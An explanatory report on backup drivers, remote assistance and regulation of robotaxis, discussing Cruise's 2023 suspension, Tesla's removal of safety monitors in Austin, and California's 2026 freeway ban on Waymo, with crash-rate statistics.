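California suspended the licence of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet before stopping (Fortune, 2025). General Motors later shut down the robotaxi fleet, which ended Uber's plan to offer Cruise's cars on its platform.

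In the Cruise crash, a backup driver might have helped after the impact. Someone inside the car would probably have realised that it had hit a person and kept it from moving again. Most discussion of backup drivers, including the crash-avoidance estimates for Tempe, concerns the seconds before an impact, but an automated system can also make the wrong decision just after one.

### Tesla's safety monitors

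Tesla decided for itself when to remove the human monitors from its robotaxis in Austin. The timing is a little uncertain. *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (HNGN, 2026) put the removal about six months before June 2026. But in August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still described slow progress and a fleet that only appeared to be running by itself. Tesla probably removed the monitors from some cars well before the rest.

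The commercial reason is probably that a robotaxi carrying a paid employee saves little on wages. Tesla has relied on mileage to make its case publicly. In July its head of AI said that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). On 3 September the company announced that it had passed one million miles without monitors in the cars (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It was also expanding beyond Austin.

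The July figure is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" covers every crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an IIHS study in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and have about a one-in-five chance of having none. Tesla's roads and definition of an incident may differ from those in the study, but the distance was too short to distinguish a very safe car from an ordinary driver.

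People also remained part of the operation after Tesla removed the monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in crash reports to NHTSA. Motorhead thought this cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have reached Level 4, the SAE category for cars that never need a driver to take over within their intended conditions. The objection is strong if the operators were driving the cars, but much weaker if they were only giving advice.

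### What a remote assistant can do

SAE has separate names for these two kinds of help, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the vehicle. In remote assistance, a person gives guidance when the vehicle cannot determine how to proceed but does not take over the driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). An assistant might confirm, for example, that a car can go around a delivery van blocking its lane, but the car still has to steer, brake and detect traffic itself.

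Remote assistance works well when a car has stopped and can wait for an answer. It cannot replace a person in the car who is ready to brake, because the remote assistant usually gets involved only after the software has detected a problem.

If Uber's software had contacted a remote assistant when it detected the emergency in Tempe, the assistant would have had 1.2 seconds to receive the video, understand it and reply. An attentive backup driver in the car could have braked earlier, without waiting for a request from the software.

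A remote driver who watched one car continuously could in theory do the same, but would have the same trouble staying attentive as someone in the car and would also depend on a wireless connection. At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet for every second of delay in the video or the braking command.

Uber's guidelines address some of these limits by suggesting that each partner describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff should respond, and how it has tested that the arrangement works. They also suggest training remote staff and limiting their hours and use of electronic devices, much as for backup drivers. These precautions are sensible for cars that can detect when they need help, but they don't address a car that makes a mistake without detecting it.

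### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo's cars made that kind of mistake in California in November 2026. On 5 November, three drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

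Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, the department's spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide at the time and began to bring them back in late July, so its first corrections lasted little more than three months on the road. The new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

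After the November order, Waymo again chose to stop driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The state's order allows this because it applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On city streets, the cars still give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel.

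Waymo has restored human backups only on the kind of road where its software failed, a more selective response than Uber's complete halt in 2018. California acted on a pattern of dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt, whereas Arizona suspended Uber only after a death.

Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Sataua reported its figures for more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 percent lower.

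Those are Waymo's own calculations, but the IIHS study also found a lower crash rate than that of human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. That is roughly 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gave reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

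Neither set of figures resolves the department's concern. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so most of the miles probably came from city streets. Construction closures also make up a small part of any journey, so a car could have an excellent average record, even over many freeway miles, and still endanger road crews. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a further difficulty with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may not describe the cars now on the road.

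Reimer also objected to calling the service autonomous, since remote staff can help the cars when they run into trouble. But remote help did not keep three cars out of the closure near Burlingame. An attentive specialist in the driver's seat could have seen the cones and braked. That attention is harder to count on at Waymo than it was at Uber, because a specialist may supervise a Waymo car for a very long time before it does anything wrong.
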